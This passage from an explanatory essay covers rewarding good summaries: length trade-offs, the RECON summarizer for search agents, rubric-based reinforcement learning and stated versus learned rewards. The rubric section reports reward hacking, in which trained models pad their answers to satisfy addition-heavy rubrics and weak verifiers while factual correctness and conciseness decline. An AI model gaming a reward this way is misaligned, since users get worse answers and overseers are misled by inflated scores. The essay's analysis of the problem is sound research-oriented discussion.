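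If each extra word counts as much as 2 percentage points of error, the best summary length is 10 words for report A and 20 for report B. The average length is then 15 words and the average error rate is 5%. Giving 20 words to A and 10 to B would keep the same average length but raise the average error rate to 20%. A fixed length for every summary would lose this reduction in error because B could not get more words than A.

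In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a later task to test a summarizer for search agents, which answer questions by running several searches. These agents normally read the retrieved passages in full, but in RECON a 3-billion-parameter model summarized the passages first, which cut the total text the agent had to read by 35%.

| Setup | Correct answers, smaller agent | Correct answers, larger agent |
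|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 30.3% | 43.1% |
| Summarizer trained only to imitate GPT-4o-mini's summaries | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Summarizer first trained to recognize relevant passages | 34.7% | 44.4% |

A summarizer trained to imitate a stronger model's summaries helped only if it had first learned which passages were relevant to a question. The comparison with full passages is harder to interpret, because the RECON agents could also retrieve more passages and search more often.

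One of the researchers read 100 of the summaries and found that 14 had left out names, dates, numbers or other information that could have affected the answer. An agent can partly make up for this by searching again, so its overall accuracy can be good even when the summaries omit information it needs. But a patient who reads one summary of a drug trial may not know that anything is missing.

The choice of task also matters, because omitting the side effect does no harm if the only question is whether the drug worked. RECON used the task only to test the summarizer, which stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the agent's success or failure never changed what the summarizer kept.

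### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "contains no incorrect statements". A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to answer medical and science questions.

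Among 12,956 classified criteria, those that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over one medical training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of the criteria for including something (correlation 0.53), but length had no correlation with meeting the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

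Three leading models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric measured completeness well enough for training to improve it, but qualities the rubric barely covered got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubric caused the decline.

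The drug-trial example has the same structure. If a rubric awards each fact points equal to its importance, a summary with distortion d scores 11.5 − d. The rubric ranks the facts correctly but doesn't penalize length, so the highest-scoring summary contains every fact. In rate-distortion terms, a rubric that only rewards additions accounts for distortion but leaves out the rate.

Verifiers can make mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini verified medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Its most common mistake was giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. A summary could similarly get full credit for "states the side effect and how often it occurred" by naming only the side effect. A stronger verifier made far fewer mistakes, but judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the original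 model.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a prompt for raising the weights of criteria about what to avoid, so that an answer that breaks one loses at least as many points as it could gain by adding content. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained with a reweighted medical rubric still scored only 25.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Making answers 42% shorter didn't help either, which is consistent with the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate. The paper attributes the problem to adding up points for separate criteria, and reports better results from grouping related criteria and judging them together.

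Summaries may be easier to control than open-ended answers because the source limits what they can correctly include. But a word limit alone wouldn't stop a summarizer from cramming in many minor facts that each earn a point.

### Stated measures and learned rewards

The main advantage of a stated measure is that people can find its faults by reading it, before they train anything. They can see that the list of key facts omits a side effect, or that 90% of a rubric's weight rewards additions. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers had to test their reward model on altered summaries to learn that it undervalued edits that shortened a summary.

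An explicit measure can't detect problems its designer didn't anticipate. None of the three scores behind SummLlama would reveal the bias in a headphone summary that quotes only favourable reviews, if every quotation is accurate and on the list of key facts. A rater who has read all the reviews might reject that summary without being able to say which rule it broke. A learned reward can reflect such judgments, but only if raters have read enough of the source to notice the problem.

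The two approaches also overlap, since a language model usually decides whether a summary contains a key fact or meets a criterion. The model can make mistakes, and training can exploit them, as it did with the weak verifier. But a person can check these decisions more easily than an overall preference, because each concerns a single fact or criterion.

Developers could combine completeness and preference by requiring certain facts and letting raters' preferences decide the rest. In the original drug-trial example, if every summary had to mention the side effect, it would replace the patient's story in the highest-reward 20-word summary. This would cut the loss from 6 to 2.5, the lowest possible. At 30 words, the requirement would cut the loss from 4 to 2. A loss of 0.5 is possible at that length, but the highest-reward summary would not reach it because raters still prefer the story to the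 trial design.

Such a requirement is stricter than a weighted average because conciseness and charm cannot make up for a missing fact. But it protects only the facts someone thought to list. If the trial had found a second serious side effect that nobody expected, whether the summary mentioned it would still depend on raters' preferences.
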